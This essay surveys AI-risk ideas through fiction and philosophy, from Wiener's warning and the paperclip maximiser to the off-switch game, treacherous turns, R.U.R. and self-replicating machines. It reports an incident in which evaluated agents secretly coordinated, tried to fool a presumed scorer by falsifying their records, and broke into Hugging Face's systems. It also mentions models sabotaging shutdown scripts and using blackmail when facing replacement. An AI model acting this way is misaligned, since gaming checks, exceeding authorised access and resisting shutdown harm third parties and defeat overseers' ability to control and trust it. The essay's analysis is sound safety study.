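The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, made the general argument in "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" (1960). If people start a machine that works too fast for them to step in, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He illustrated this with "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), in which a couple wish for two hundred pounds and receive it as compensation for their son's death. He also imagined a machine that plans a war by the rules of a war game. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and destroy the country.

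Wiener's warning depends on people being unable to step in. An owner who can stop a machine partway can recover from a poorly worded order, because the first bad results will show what the order left out. Sledge could have corrected the humanoids' motto if he had left himself a way to change them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the problem its best-known abstract form in a 2003 paper and developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined a machine far more capable than people whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would turn the Earth, and later much of space, into paperclips and factories to make them. It would have no hatred of people, but they use land, energy and metal that could go into paperclips, and its goal gives it no reason to spare them.

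Bostrom argues that asking for only a million paperclips would not remove the danger if the machine tries to make success as likely as possible. It could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, so it would use more and more resources to check. A machine that stopped once it was 95% sure would probably be safer, but it could still reach that level of certainty in a destructive way.

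Bostrom's example shows that a highly capable machine can still have a senseless goal, and that a harmless goal can be dangerous without limits on how the machine pursues it. The example isn't a forecast, and it provides little evidence about how likely anyone is to build a machine with one fixed goal and no other concerns. The language models behind today's AI systems contain no line of code with an instruction to maximise something. Their behaviour comes from learning to predict text and from further training that rewards some answers and not others.

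### Wouldn't a clever machine know what people meant?

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that these scenarios contradict themselves, because they require a machine brilliant enough to take over the world but foolish enough to misunderstand a simple request. He argues that intelligence includes working out what a speaker means in context and balancing conflicting goals, so a machine that couldn't do either wouldn't be clever enough to be dangerous.

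The usual reply is that understanding an intention is different from pursuing it. A tax lawyer may know exactly what a legislature meant by a rule and use that knowledge to find a way around it. Bostrom says that a machine, too, may well understand that its programmers meant something else, but its goal is what they wrote. Williamson's story fits this reply better than it fits Pinker's objection. Underhill's old household robot is stupid, and he has to repeat "stop" slowly and at the right pitch before it obeys, while the humanoids understand people very well and confine them anyway.

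Early examples of misspecified goals in real AI don't show whether a machine that understood its designers' intent would still obey literally, because those systems were too simple to understand anything. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent trained on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, where players score by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race. It scored about 20% more than human players on average. Its designers wanted it to win the race, but they had rewarded points, and the agent had no information about the intended goal.

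Language models have some grasp of the difference, which counts in Pinker's favour. If someone asks a current chatbot how to prevent accidents at home, it will suggest stair gates and smoke alarms, not padded rooms. It fills in a reasonable *w* because the text it learned from is full of people's ordinary preferences. Stories in which a machine misreads an everyday request now look dated. But this shows only that the models can usually work out what people mean and usually act on it. The harder test is a case where what people meant differs from what would earn a high score.

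### The break-in at Hugging Face

Such a case occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, from a target program by using a particular weakness in it. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible.

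The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to Greenblatt's short summary of the investigation (2026), the agents needed only four hours to find a general way to produce correct flags without doing the tasks.

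The agents then held back from relying on it because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would inspect the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it, partly by falsifying their own records. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents took part. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags.

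Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main motive seems to have been learning how the scorer worked, not stealing answers. They used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer or get at its code, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These figures are rough because the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail and the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

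The incident supports the reply to Pinker. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined in August, agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and the investigators found no case where one concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These transcripts are evidence against Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models may not have thought of what they were doing as cheating.

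Understanding occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another proposed to the group that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. A third objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get into a system, and the agent that proposed it dropped the plan. But such scruples rarely had much effect. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to.

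This partly fits the pattern of the stories. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its agents could exploit particular weaknesses, but the agents pursued a passing score, as Wiener's war machine pursues a win on points. Nobody asked for the attack, so it wasn't misuse. It also doesn't look much like rebellion, because although the agents tried hard to deceive the automatic scorer, the investigators found only rare and weak signs of intent to deceive people.

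Other parts fit badly. Williamson's humanoids never break their order, whereas these agents knowingly went beyond the limits of their task, so "literal obedience" is the wrong description. They weren't simply maximising their score either. An agent that cared only about its score and knew how OpenAI calculated it would have submitted the flag on the first day, but these agents were trying to satisfy a scorer that existed only in their reading of a research paper. Many also put the group's interests ahead of their own, and some risked ruining their own task so that others would learn something. Often they had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help.

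The evidence also comes from an unusual group of agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands, and most never appeared on the message board. Those that did were often stuck on impossible tasks. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for roughly 5%. So the incident shows that a language model can understand what people want and still act against it, but not how often other models would.

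Later findings make it harder to treat the attack as a single accident. OpenAI reported that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which describes the company's technical report, adds that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot".

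It is uncertain whether a misspecified goal caused the agents' behaviour. One plausible explanation is that OpenAI's training rewarded passing scores, including some that models got by cheating, and so taught them to pursue whatever a scorer would accept. If so, the omission was in the training rather than in the instructions for ExploitGym, and better-worded instructions would have made little difference. The outside investigators didn't test this explanation because their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

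## Resistance to being switched off: self-preservation and revolt

Sheckley's watchbirds resist being switched off because they count themselves among the living things they protect. Most other fictional machines that resist shutdown either have a task they can't finish if they are off or are rebelling against somebody who has wronged them, as a prisoner or slave might.

Writers often blend the two motives, but they call for different remedies. Better treatment might stop a machine that resists because it was wronged, whether or not its task was finished. It would not stop a machine that cares only about its task, though that machine should let people switch it off once it is no longer needed for the task.

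### HAL, Skynet and Ava

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. Two astronauts, Bowman and Poole, are awake, and three others are in hibernation. HAL reports that a part of the ship's antenna is about to fail. The astronauts find nothing wrong with it, and HAL blames human error. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod where HAL can't hear them and agree to disconnect him if he proves wrong, but he reads their lips through the window. He kills Poole and the three sleepers, then refuses to let Bowman back into the ship, saying the mission is too important for Bowman to jeopardise. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and disconnects him.

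The film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) hardly explains why HAL goes wrong. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Stanley Kubrick, gave a reason in his novel of the same year, and the sequel *2010* (novel 1982, film 1984) repeats it. HAL's designers built him to process information without distorting or concealing it. Officials then ordered him to hide the purpose of the mission from the astronauts Bowman and Poole, and he couldn't do both. In the novel, the threat of disconnection makes the conflict worse, because HAL has never slept and doesn't know that one can wake up again.

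HAL has a mission to protect and also something like a fear of death, but a scene in the sequel suggests that the fear is the weaker motive. The new crew can escape from Jupiter only by sacrificing the old ship, with HAL on board. His designer, Dr Chandra, eventually tells him this, and HAL thanks him for the truth and does his part. If HAL had wanted above all to survive, he would have refused. On this reading, his orders caused the killings in *2001*, and better orders could have prevented them.

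In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet is an American military computer. Like the missile computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), it controls the weapons before anyone has reason to fear it. When it becomes self-aware in the second film, its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet launches missiles at Russia because it expects the Russian counter-attack to kill its enemies at home.

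Neither film explains why Skynet wants to stay on. Both assume that the wish to survive comes with self-awareness, which is a weak point in the plot, since a machine could be self-aware without caring whether it survives. The story would make more sense if Skynet were still following its original purpose. A defence system can't defend anything while it is off, so it might class the people trying to switch it off as attackers.

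In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), Nathan keeps Ava, a robot he built, locked in his remote house. He invites a young programmer, Caleb, to judge whether she has a mind. She asks Caleb what will happen if she fails his test, and whether anyone tests him and might switch him off. Nathan later says that he intends to wipe her memory for the next model, and that the real test was whether she could use Caleb to escape. She has already succeeded, because Caleb has reprogrammed the doors to let her out. Ava and another robot kill Nathan, and Ava leaves Caleb locked inside.

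Ava has been wronged, and she also wants to stand at a busy crossing and watch people. Killing Nathan serves both motives. Abandoning Caleb is harder to explain as revenge because he has tried to help her, but he knows what she is and could tell others. Ava never explains herself, so viewers can't tell whether she sees him as a threat, resents him, or no longer needs him.

### From having a goal to wanting to survive

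An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with many other goals. Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that staying switched on is such a goal, and Bostrom developed the idea in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). "The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats Stuart Russell's short version of the argument, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

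1. The machine has a goal and chooses its actions by how well they serve that goal.
2. For most goals, the machine is less likely to succeed if somebody switches it off.
3. The machine can foresee a shutdown and prevent it at a cost, in terms of its own goal, that is lower than the loss from being off.
4. Its goal gives no weight to letting people stop it.

Such a machine will therefore try to prevent shutdown, even if nobody programmed it to value its life and it feels no fear. Bostrom gives similar reasons for a machine to keep its goals unchanged, improve its own mind, develop technology and gather resources.

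The first premise doesn't hold for every clever machine. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why a system couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting anything, as most technology does now. That may be true of a tool, but an agent by definition chooses steps towards a goal, and companies build agents because they are useful. Some current systems already show signs of the predicted behaviour. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that some language models had sabotaged a shutdown script to keep solving maths problems, and other models have used blackmail in tests where they faced replacement. But such behaviour could also come from training that rewards finishing a task regardless of obstacles, so it doesn't show that the models had reasoned their way to wanting to survive.

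Gallow mainly objects to inferring that something is worth pursuing because it is useful. A billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire, because trying would take up his time and he would probably fail. A common reply is that such pursuits would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is already assuming something about what the machine wants.

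He then asks what a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, would do if her desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He represents her desires as a function that gives each possible world a number, which is higher the more she would like that world. The numbers for different worlds are independent and have the same average. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected number. She is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, so if she can only resist a shutdown or allow it, the odds are even. With three or more acts the odds can differ, but each of *n* acts has a probability of at least 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup> of being chosen, which is 25% for three.

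Gallow does find some tendencies that hold even for random desires. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. She also tends to choose acts that give her more choices later. Suppose there are ten prizes, offered one a day, and taking one ends the game. The first prize is her favourite only one time in ten, so nine times in ten she will wait. But this preference for more choices isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose she can either stop in safety or play Russian roulette, and will face the same choice again if she lives. She is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices.

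Of Sia's tendencies, the most relevant to shutdown is her tendency to keep her present desires. Suppose a change of desires would make her choose *a* over *b*, while keeping her desires would let her choose whichever she prefers. There are then three possible outcomes: *a* with her old desires, *b* with her old desires, and *a* with new ones. If their values come from the same distribution, there is a two-in-three chance that her favourite is one in which she keeps her desires. Gallow accepts that Sia may therefore resist a shutdown meant to change what she wants. Unlike Bostrom, he doesn't think this makes human extinction the default outcome, because a tendency can make an action more likely without making it likely.

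The weakness of Gallow's result is that nobody gives machines random desires. He grants the random draw for the sake of argument because Bostrom holds that intelligence is compatible with any goal. But people build machines for jobs, and most jobs need the machine to keep running for a while. In one of Gallow's own examples, Sia wants only to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. He rightly points out that stockpiling resources would only delay the milk, but she does need to stay switched on until she gets back from the shop. After that she has no reason to resist. The reason to resist seems to be real and to grow with the length of the task, and a machine told to calculate as many digits of π as possible never finishes.

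Other philosophers have attacked the idea that a rational agent must protect its goals. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent that drops a goal doesn't fail to take the means to it, because it no longer has that goal. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of the paper is that people may well build machines that evaluate the whole future by their present values, and such a machine would already count a later change of goal as a loss. The timing problem is also only about whether to keep a goal, so a machine that does keep its goal still has Omohundro's reason to stay on.

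The argument is strongest for an agent with a long task and an easy way to prevent shutdown. HAL has a long mission and controls the ship's doors and life support. The argument can't establish how often real machines will meet these conditions, because that depends on how people build and use them.

### Good conduct while weak

A machine that aims to avoid shutdown has a reason to behave well as long as resistance would fail. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls this danger a treacherous turn. The machine cooperates while it is weak, because its makers would otherwise stop or alter it, and acts on its real goals once they can no longer do so. Its good behaviour under test is therefore weak evidence of what it will do later.

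Suppose, for illustration, that a company thinks there is a 10% chance its machine is only pretending to be loyal, and then watches it behave perfectly for 1,000 days. If a pretender never slips, it would produce the same record as a loyal machine, so the chance is still 10%. If a pretender has a 1-in-1,000 chance of slipping each day, it would get through 1,000 days without a slip about 37% of the time, so the company can lower its estimate to about 4%. How reassuring the record is depends on how good the machine is at pretending, which the company would have to find out some other way.

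This also suggests how people might catch such a machine, since its early attempts at deception may be clumsy enough to notice. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, left investigators a long trail of messages about their attempts to fool the scorer. But if a company merely trains away every clumsy attempt, the machine may learn to deceive more skillfully rather than to stop deceiving.

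A machine can be treacherous without valuing its own survival. Bostrom suggests that a machine might let its programmers scrap it if it expected them to give its successor the same goal. It could even malfunction in a reassuring way so that they trusted the next model more.

Ava comes close to a treacherous turn, since she charms Caleb while she needs him and abandons him as soon as she is free. Nathan knows that she may be acting and designs his test with that in mind, but he underestimates what she has already persuaded Caleb to do. The change in her behaviour doesn't prove that her feelings were false all along, because a machine may also behave well at first and badly later if something happens to it in between. Its makers needed a better test if it was hiding its aims, but their test could have been accurate at the time if its aims changed afterwards.

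### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether a machine could have a reason of its own to leave its off switch alone. If it could, the argument's fourth premise would no longer hold. In their game, a robot wants only what is good for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can switch itself off, take the action it has in mind without giving the human a chance to object, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to press the switch.

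Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the human never errs, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so letting her decide is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot does best by leaving the switch alone and letting her stop it, because her decision gives it information it didn't have.

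Now suppose she chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Letting her decide is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e*, or 8 − 12*e*. This falls below 4 when *e* exceeds one third, and the robot then does better by acting without letting her decide.

The human in *The Off-Switch Game* is more realistic, because she errs less often when more is at stake. She allows an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a higher β means worse judgement. If β is 10, she wrongly blocks the good action 27% of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only 12% of the time. Letting her decide is then worth about 5.4, so the robot still leaves the switch alone. If she pressed it at random, the robot would learn nothing from her choice and would never do better by waiting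 for her.

The robot's patience also depends on how uncertain it is. If the error rate and payoffs stay the same, the limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Human error rate above which it acts without her |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 99% | 2% |
| 100% | any error at all |

A robot is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't show the child a big red off switch. But the same reasoning will lead a robot that is confident enough and wrong to ignore a competent adult. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the balance designers would have to strike. A robot too sure of what people want has little reason to accept correction, while one too unsure keeps asking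 and is of little use. A robot that learns from people will also become surer over time, so its incentive to accept correction may fade as they come to trust it.

HAL fits the last row of the table. He says that no computer of his series has ever made a mistake, and he blames the antenna problem on people. The officials have also kept the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole, the two people with access to the switch. This secrecy conflicts with HAL's design and gives him grounds to think the two men poor judges of whether to disconnect him.

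The robot in the game has no interests of its own, so only the human's interests count. No one can wrong the robot, so the game doesn't cover the motive behind the older stories of revolt.

### Wronged by their makers

In *Frankenstein*, Victor Frankenstein makes a creature out of dead bodies and runs away when it comes to life. The creature learns to speak by watching a poor family through a gap in a wall, and he secretly gathers firewood for them. When he shows himself, the son beats him. He rescues a girl from drowning, and her companion shoots him. He kills only after these attacks, starting with Victor's young brother. He tells Victor that misery made him a fiend and that he will be good again if Victor makes him a companion. Victor begins the work, then destroys it because he fears what the pair might do, and the creature kills Victor's friend and Victor's bride.

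Frankenstein's creature has no task, and he isn't trying to survive, since he ends the novel planning to burn himself to death. He is stronger than the people around him from the start, so his early kindness can't be an act put on out of weakness, as a machine's might be. This supports his claim that cruelty changed him, though it doesn't excuse framing an innocent servant for his first murder. Victor loses control of him mostly by leaving before the creature has done anything that needs correcting.

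In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, in the English version of 1923, the wrong takes place across an industry instead of in a workshop. Čapek's Robots are artificial people made from chemical paste, not metal. Young Rossum, an engineer, left out everything human that doesn't help with work, such as feeling happy or playing the piano. Domin, the general manager, says that the best worker is the cheapest. The company now sells a Robot for 150 dollars, down from 10,000 fifteen years earlier, and each does the work of two and a half men. Its business manager, Busman, expects any factory that doesn't buy them to fail.

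In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, a Robot occasionally drops whatever it is holding, stands still and gnashes its teeth. The managers call this Robot's Cramp and send the Robot to the stamping mill to be crushed. Domin thinks the cramp is a flaw in the works, but Helena Glory of the Humanity League thinks it is a soul. Dr Gall, the chief physiologist, is developing nerves that feel pain, "for industrial reasons", because Robots break their fingers in machines without noticing. *Why Do Robots Rebel?* (Higbie, 2012) describes the cramp as a side effect of these nerves, but the managers discuss it while Gall is still working on them. The first signs of defiance therefore come from the ordinary cheap model, which has no pain nerves.

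Ten years later, people have stopped having children. Workers have rioted against the Robots, and the workers' opponents have given the Robots guns to put the riots down. Governments have turned Robots into soldiers. Helena, now married to Domin, has persuaded Gall to make some Robots more human, hoping that Robots and people would then understand one another. Gall has secretly changed a few hundred, who lead the rest in a worldwide revolt.

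Every attempt to fix the problem comes too late or makes things worse. Domin plans factories in every country, each making Robots that will hate the Robots of other nations. Helena burns the only copy of the formula to stop production, and the managers discover this just as they are about to offer the formula in exchange for their lives. The Robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. He can't recreate the formula, so the Robots face extinction too, until two of them fall in love and seem able to have children.

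*R.U.R.* contains all six stages of escalation, and people choose most of them for money or military advantage. Near the end, Busman, who set the Robots' prices, says that demand, not the managers, determined how many the company made. He is expressing the idea that technology follows a course nobody chose.

### Slaves, workers and the right to control

Čapek's play opened in 1921, soon after the Russian Revolution and during a worldwide wave of strikes, and its first audiences didn't necessarily see it as a warning about machines. Higbie finds that labour reviewers usually identified with the Robots to some degree, while the mainstream press sided with the human characters. During the 1930s, as people grew more worried that machines would take their jobs, the robot became a metal figure and lost much of its connection with revolt.

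American companies also made the robot tame. Between 1927 and 1940, Westinghouse advertised its products with remote-controlled mechanical men and women. Dustin Abnet, a historian quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, argues that these robots offered every customer a slave of their own and drew on romantic white myths about slavery.

Dihal takes the comparison with slavery further in *Enslaved Minds*, which discusses *R.U.R.*, the film *Blade Runner* (1982) and Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels (2014–16). She argues that people who have lived in ease have mostly done so by passing their work to an exploited underclass. Machines raise a new moral question only when they are given minds, rather than just physical strength. Human slaves were justified in rebelling, so intelligent machines might be too.

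Her argument depends on the word "might", because a machine can be intelligent without having experiences or interests, and in that case there is nobody to enslave. Fiction makes it too easy to assume that robots have experiences, because actors play them and the audience can see suffering in a human face. A robot that stands for human workers has a right to revolt because the workers do, but that does not show whether a real machine would have the same right.

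One possible solution is to build servants that don't mind serving. When Domin wants to show Helena that his typist, Sulla, is a Robot, he orders another Robot to have her cut open, and Sulla doesn't object. Williamson's humanoids achieve something similar with surgery, and most readers find the result horrible. But the surgery took away wishes their patients already had, while Sulla apparently never had any. If she didn't, it is hard to say who has been harmed. The managers are poor judges of whether Robots have wishes, though, since they profit from Robots having none and destroy every Robot that seems to have any.

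The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) asks whether people should want control over AI at all. As Chin and colleagues summarise his argument, self-control is usually good, but control over others amounts to slavery, so some kinds of control over AI may be bad. Vacek (2023) replies that limited but considerable control is still desirable. The two positions may be compatible, because parents and employers have limited control over others without owning them.

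The definition of control that Chin and colleagues use avoids part of the dispute, since a town can control its bread supply without owning the baker. Similarly, people could give up some of their power over intelligent machines and still get what they need, as long as the machines had reasons to cooperate. This works only if people can do without some of the machines' labour or have something to offer in return. In *R.U.R.*, people have made themselves dependent on the Robots, and the only thing the Robots need from them is the formula.

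The revolt in *R.U.R.* is a safety failure by ordinary engineering standards, whatever the Robots deserved. The company secretly changed the Robots, without testing the change, after governments had already armed them.

Whether it is also a just rebellion depends on which Robots could be wronged. Gall's few hundred almost certainly could, since they have wants of their own and their owners can still send them to the stamping mill. They were entitled to refuse to work and probably to fight for their freedom. The case for the other millions is less clear. The company has been wronging them since the first sale, unless they are as empty as Domin says. If they are that empty, the leaders are using them as a weapon, much as the governments did, and the revolt looks more like a coup.

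The Robots use their victory to kill nearly everyone on Earth, including people who never owned a Robot and would have freed them. Neither possibility justifies this. The revolt is a safety failure and begins as a rebellion with a just cause, but the extermination is a crime that the cause doesn't excuse, just as the creature's loneliness doesn't excuse murdering a child.

The two judgements also lead to conflicting remedies. Someone who sees only a safety failure will want more obedient Robots, and so arrives at something like Domin's plan for factories that teach Robots to hate one another, while someone who sees only an injustice will want to free armed Robots at once and hope they do no harm. The remedies did not conflict earlier, when the first Robots threw down their tools and gnashed their teeth. A careful engineer and a decent employer would both have stopped production then to find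 out why.

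## Machines that copy themselves

The Robots in *R.U.R.* can't make more Robots without Rossum's formula, so Helena ends production by burning it. Other fictional machines carry their own instructions and build copies of themselves from whatever they find. Switching one off does little because the others go on copying, and destroying a single document or factory wouldn't stop them all.

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine needs to copy itself. It must contain a description of itself and a part that can build whatever a description specifies. It uses the description twice, once as instructions for building the new machine and once as text to copy into it. If the text is copied with a mistake, the new machine may differ slightly from its parent, and its own copies will inherit the difference.

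Machines that copy themselves can evolve if the copies inherit mistakes. Butler's steam engines evolved too, but only through owners who chose which ones to replace. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 farm robots pull weeds and copy themselves every ten hours. A mistake produces one robot that never pulls weeds, and the time it saves lets it copy itself every five hours. If nothing limits them, there will be about a million of each kind after 100 hours, and after 150 hours the idle robots will outnumber the working ones by about 33 to 1. The idle robots spread because they spend weeding time on copying, even though nobody wanted them and they have no desire to spread. A farmer could prevent this by comparing each new robot with the original design and scrapping any that differ, but only while there are few enough robots to check.

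### Weapons and factories left to run themselves

Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953) takes place late in a war between the Soviet Union and an American-led alliance. The Americans use claws, small bladed machines that burrow through the ash and kill anyone who isn't wearing a protective tab. Automatic underground factories build the claws. Nobody wants to work near them, so people let the factories design new models on their own, and the new models seem to be winning the war.

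The Russians ask for a meeting, and an American major, Hendricks, crosses the lines. A thin boy with a teddy bear follows him until Russian soldiers shoot the boy, who turns out to be a machine. The Russians have identified two models that look human, a wounded soldier (the First Variety) and the boy (the Third). When soldiers take pity on one and let it into their bunker, dozens more follow. Nobody knows what the Second Variety looks like, so the survivors suspect one another, and a soldier named Klaus kills a comrade who turns out to be human. Klaus later proves to be a machine. The injured Hendricks helps a woman called Tasso leave in the only rocket to the Moon base, where his government is hiding. Then he reads the plate on Klaus's remains, which marks him as the Fourth Variety, and realises that Tasso is the Second when he sees a crowd of identical Tassos walking towards him.

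Dick doesn't explain how the factories choose their designs, but the designs that spread are those that get into bunkers, and the most successful disguises exploit the soldiers' kindness. The Americans relied on the claws recognising a tab, but the human-looking models kill Americans as well. Hendricks's last thought is that Tasso's bomb was designed to destroy the other varieties. That fits selection, since with people nearly gone, each variety's main rivals are the others.

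The machines in Dick's "Autofac" (1955) are automatic factories, not weapons. They supplied people during another war, and five years after it ended they still deliver food and household goods, using up the raw materials that survivors would need to make their own. When a group of survivors smashes a delivery, the truck unloads an identical one. The survivors then complain that the milk is "pizzled", a word they invented. The factory can't classify the complaint, so it sends a machine that can talk, but nothing they tell this machine gets the factory to stop.

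Finally the survivors pile up scarce tungsten to make neighbouring factories fight over it. The plan works, but the fighting damages their own settlement and the deliveries end. When they later enter the ruined factory, they find its lowest levels still running and firing out capsules of tiny machines that assemble new factories where they land. Some capsules may be leaving the Earth. The survivors' plan for defeating a factory in a known place is no use against factories that spread this way.

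### A swarm with no mind

In Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964), a spaceship lands on the desert planet Regis III to find out what happened to the crew of another ship, who died with plenty of food on board. The biologist Lauda suggests that alien robots reached the planet millions of years ago and went on reproducing after their makers died. They competed for energy and materials, and the large, clever ones lost. Among the winners were tiny metal "flies" that run on sunlight and can do almost nothing on their own. When disturbed, they gather into clouds whose magnetic fields can erase the memory of a person or a computer. The crew died because the clouds had made them forget how to look after themselves.

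The crew of the *Invincible* send out their most powerful vehicle, the Cyclops, which carries an antimatter weapon. The cloud scrambles its computer, and the crew have to destroy the Cyclops when it attacks them. Nobody can bargain with the cloud or frighten it, because it has no mind, and it easily replaces the flies that burn in battle. Rohan, the ship's second-in-command, comes to think that people should leave the planet alone.

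Lauda's theory is a guess within the novel, but a reasonable one. Intelligence evolves only where its benefits outweigh the energy it uses, which is why bacteria vastly outnumber apes. The flies haven't conquered everything either, since fish survive in the planet's sea and the flies show no sign of spreading to other worlds. The crew can't defeat the cloud, but they keep a good deal of control in Chin and colleagues' sense, because they can give up the goal of conquering Regis III and fly home.

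### Robots that nobody can recall

In the video game *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017), people lose control of military robots that copy themselves, and they have nowhere else to go. The game takes place about a thousand years after these events, which the player learns about from recordings. In the 2060s, a company owned by Ted Faro sells robots that can build more of themselves and, in an emergency, turn plants and animals into fuel. One group stops responding to commands. The company has protected the robots with encryption so that no enemy can take them over, and it has kept no back door for itself. Breaking the codes would take decades, but the engineer Elisabet Sobeck calculates that the robots will consume all life on Earth in little more than a year.

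Sobeck's solution is an artificial intelligence that will keep working on the codes after everyone is dead, shut the robots down, and then bring back life, including people, from stored material. It succeeds, but too late to save anyone alive at the time. Faro's error resembles that of Sledge, who locked himself out of his humanoids when he secured them against misuse. Copying makes the error worse, because an army could have worn down a fixed number of robots while it waited for the codes, but these robots replace their losses by consuming the countryside.

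### Grey goo

Faro's robots are the size of vehicles and buildings. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler considered much smaller machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about building things atom by atom. He imagined a replicator of about a billion atoms, floating in a bottle of chemicals, that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. The two machines then make two more, and the number keeps doubling. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion replicators, with a total weight of about a milligram. At that rate, they would weigh a tonne within a day and more than the Earth within two days. Drexler called replicators that spread uncontrollably and destroy life "gray goo", though he noted that they might not be grey or gooey.

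Drexler added that the bottle would run dry long before then. Outside the bottle, a replicator needs the right elements, so a machine made mainly of carbon can't make many copies of itself from granite. Living things are rich in carbon, which is why the worry is usually about the biosphere.

Replicators also need energy, most of which ends up as heat. Robert Freitas, a researcher on molecular machines, studied the consequences in "Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators" (2000), where "ecophagy" means eating the environment. He assumed that turning living matter into machines takes about 100 million joules per kilogram. At that rate, a kilogram of replicators that doubled in 1,000 seconds would give off an average of 100 kilowatts, as much as thirty electric kettles boiling in the space of one. Replicators that grew slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would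 need around 20 months to consume the biosphere, and faster ones would run hotter and be easier to spot. Freitas concluded that people could detect an outbreak early, and he recommended constant infrared surveillance from satellites. But detection helps only if people can act on it, and in *Horizon Zero Dawn* everyone can see the robots but nobody can stop them.

Copying errors slow growth too. Suppose a replicator's instructions contain a million characters and it miscopies, on average, one character in a million. About 37% of its copies will be perfect. If every error is fatal to the copy, each round multiplies the population by 1.37 instead of 2, and after 36 rounds there are about 80,000 machines instead of 69 billion. In reality, some errors would be harmless, and a few would help the machine spread. Designers who allow more copying errors therefore get more evolution but slower growth.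 Stories tend to give their machines both fast growth and rapid evolution.

Growth that meets a limit often follows a logistic curve, in which the population grows at the rate *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*). Here *N* is the number of machines, *r* is their unrestricted growth rate, and *K* is the largest number their surroundings can support. While *N* is tiny compared with *K*, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As *N* approaches *K*, growth falls towards zero. The table uses Drexler's doubling time and an invented limit of one billion machines.

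| Time | Exponential growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 hours | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 5.6 hours | 1.05 million | 1.05 million |
| 8.3 hours | 1.07 billion | 0.52 billion |
| 10 hours | 69 billion | 0.99 billion |

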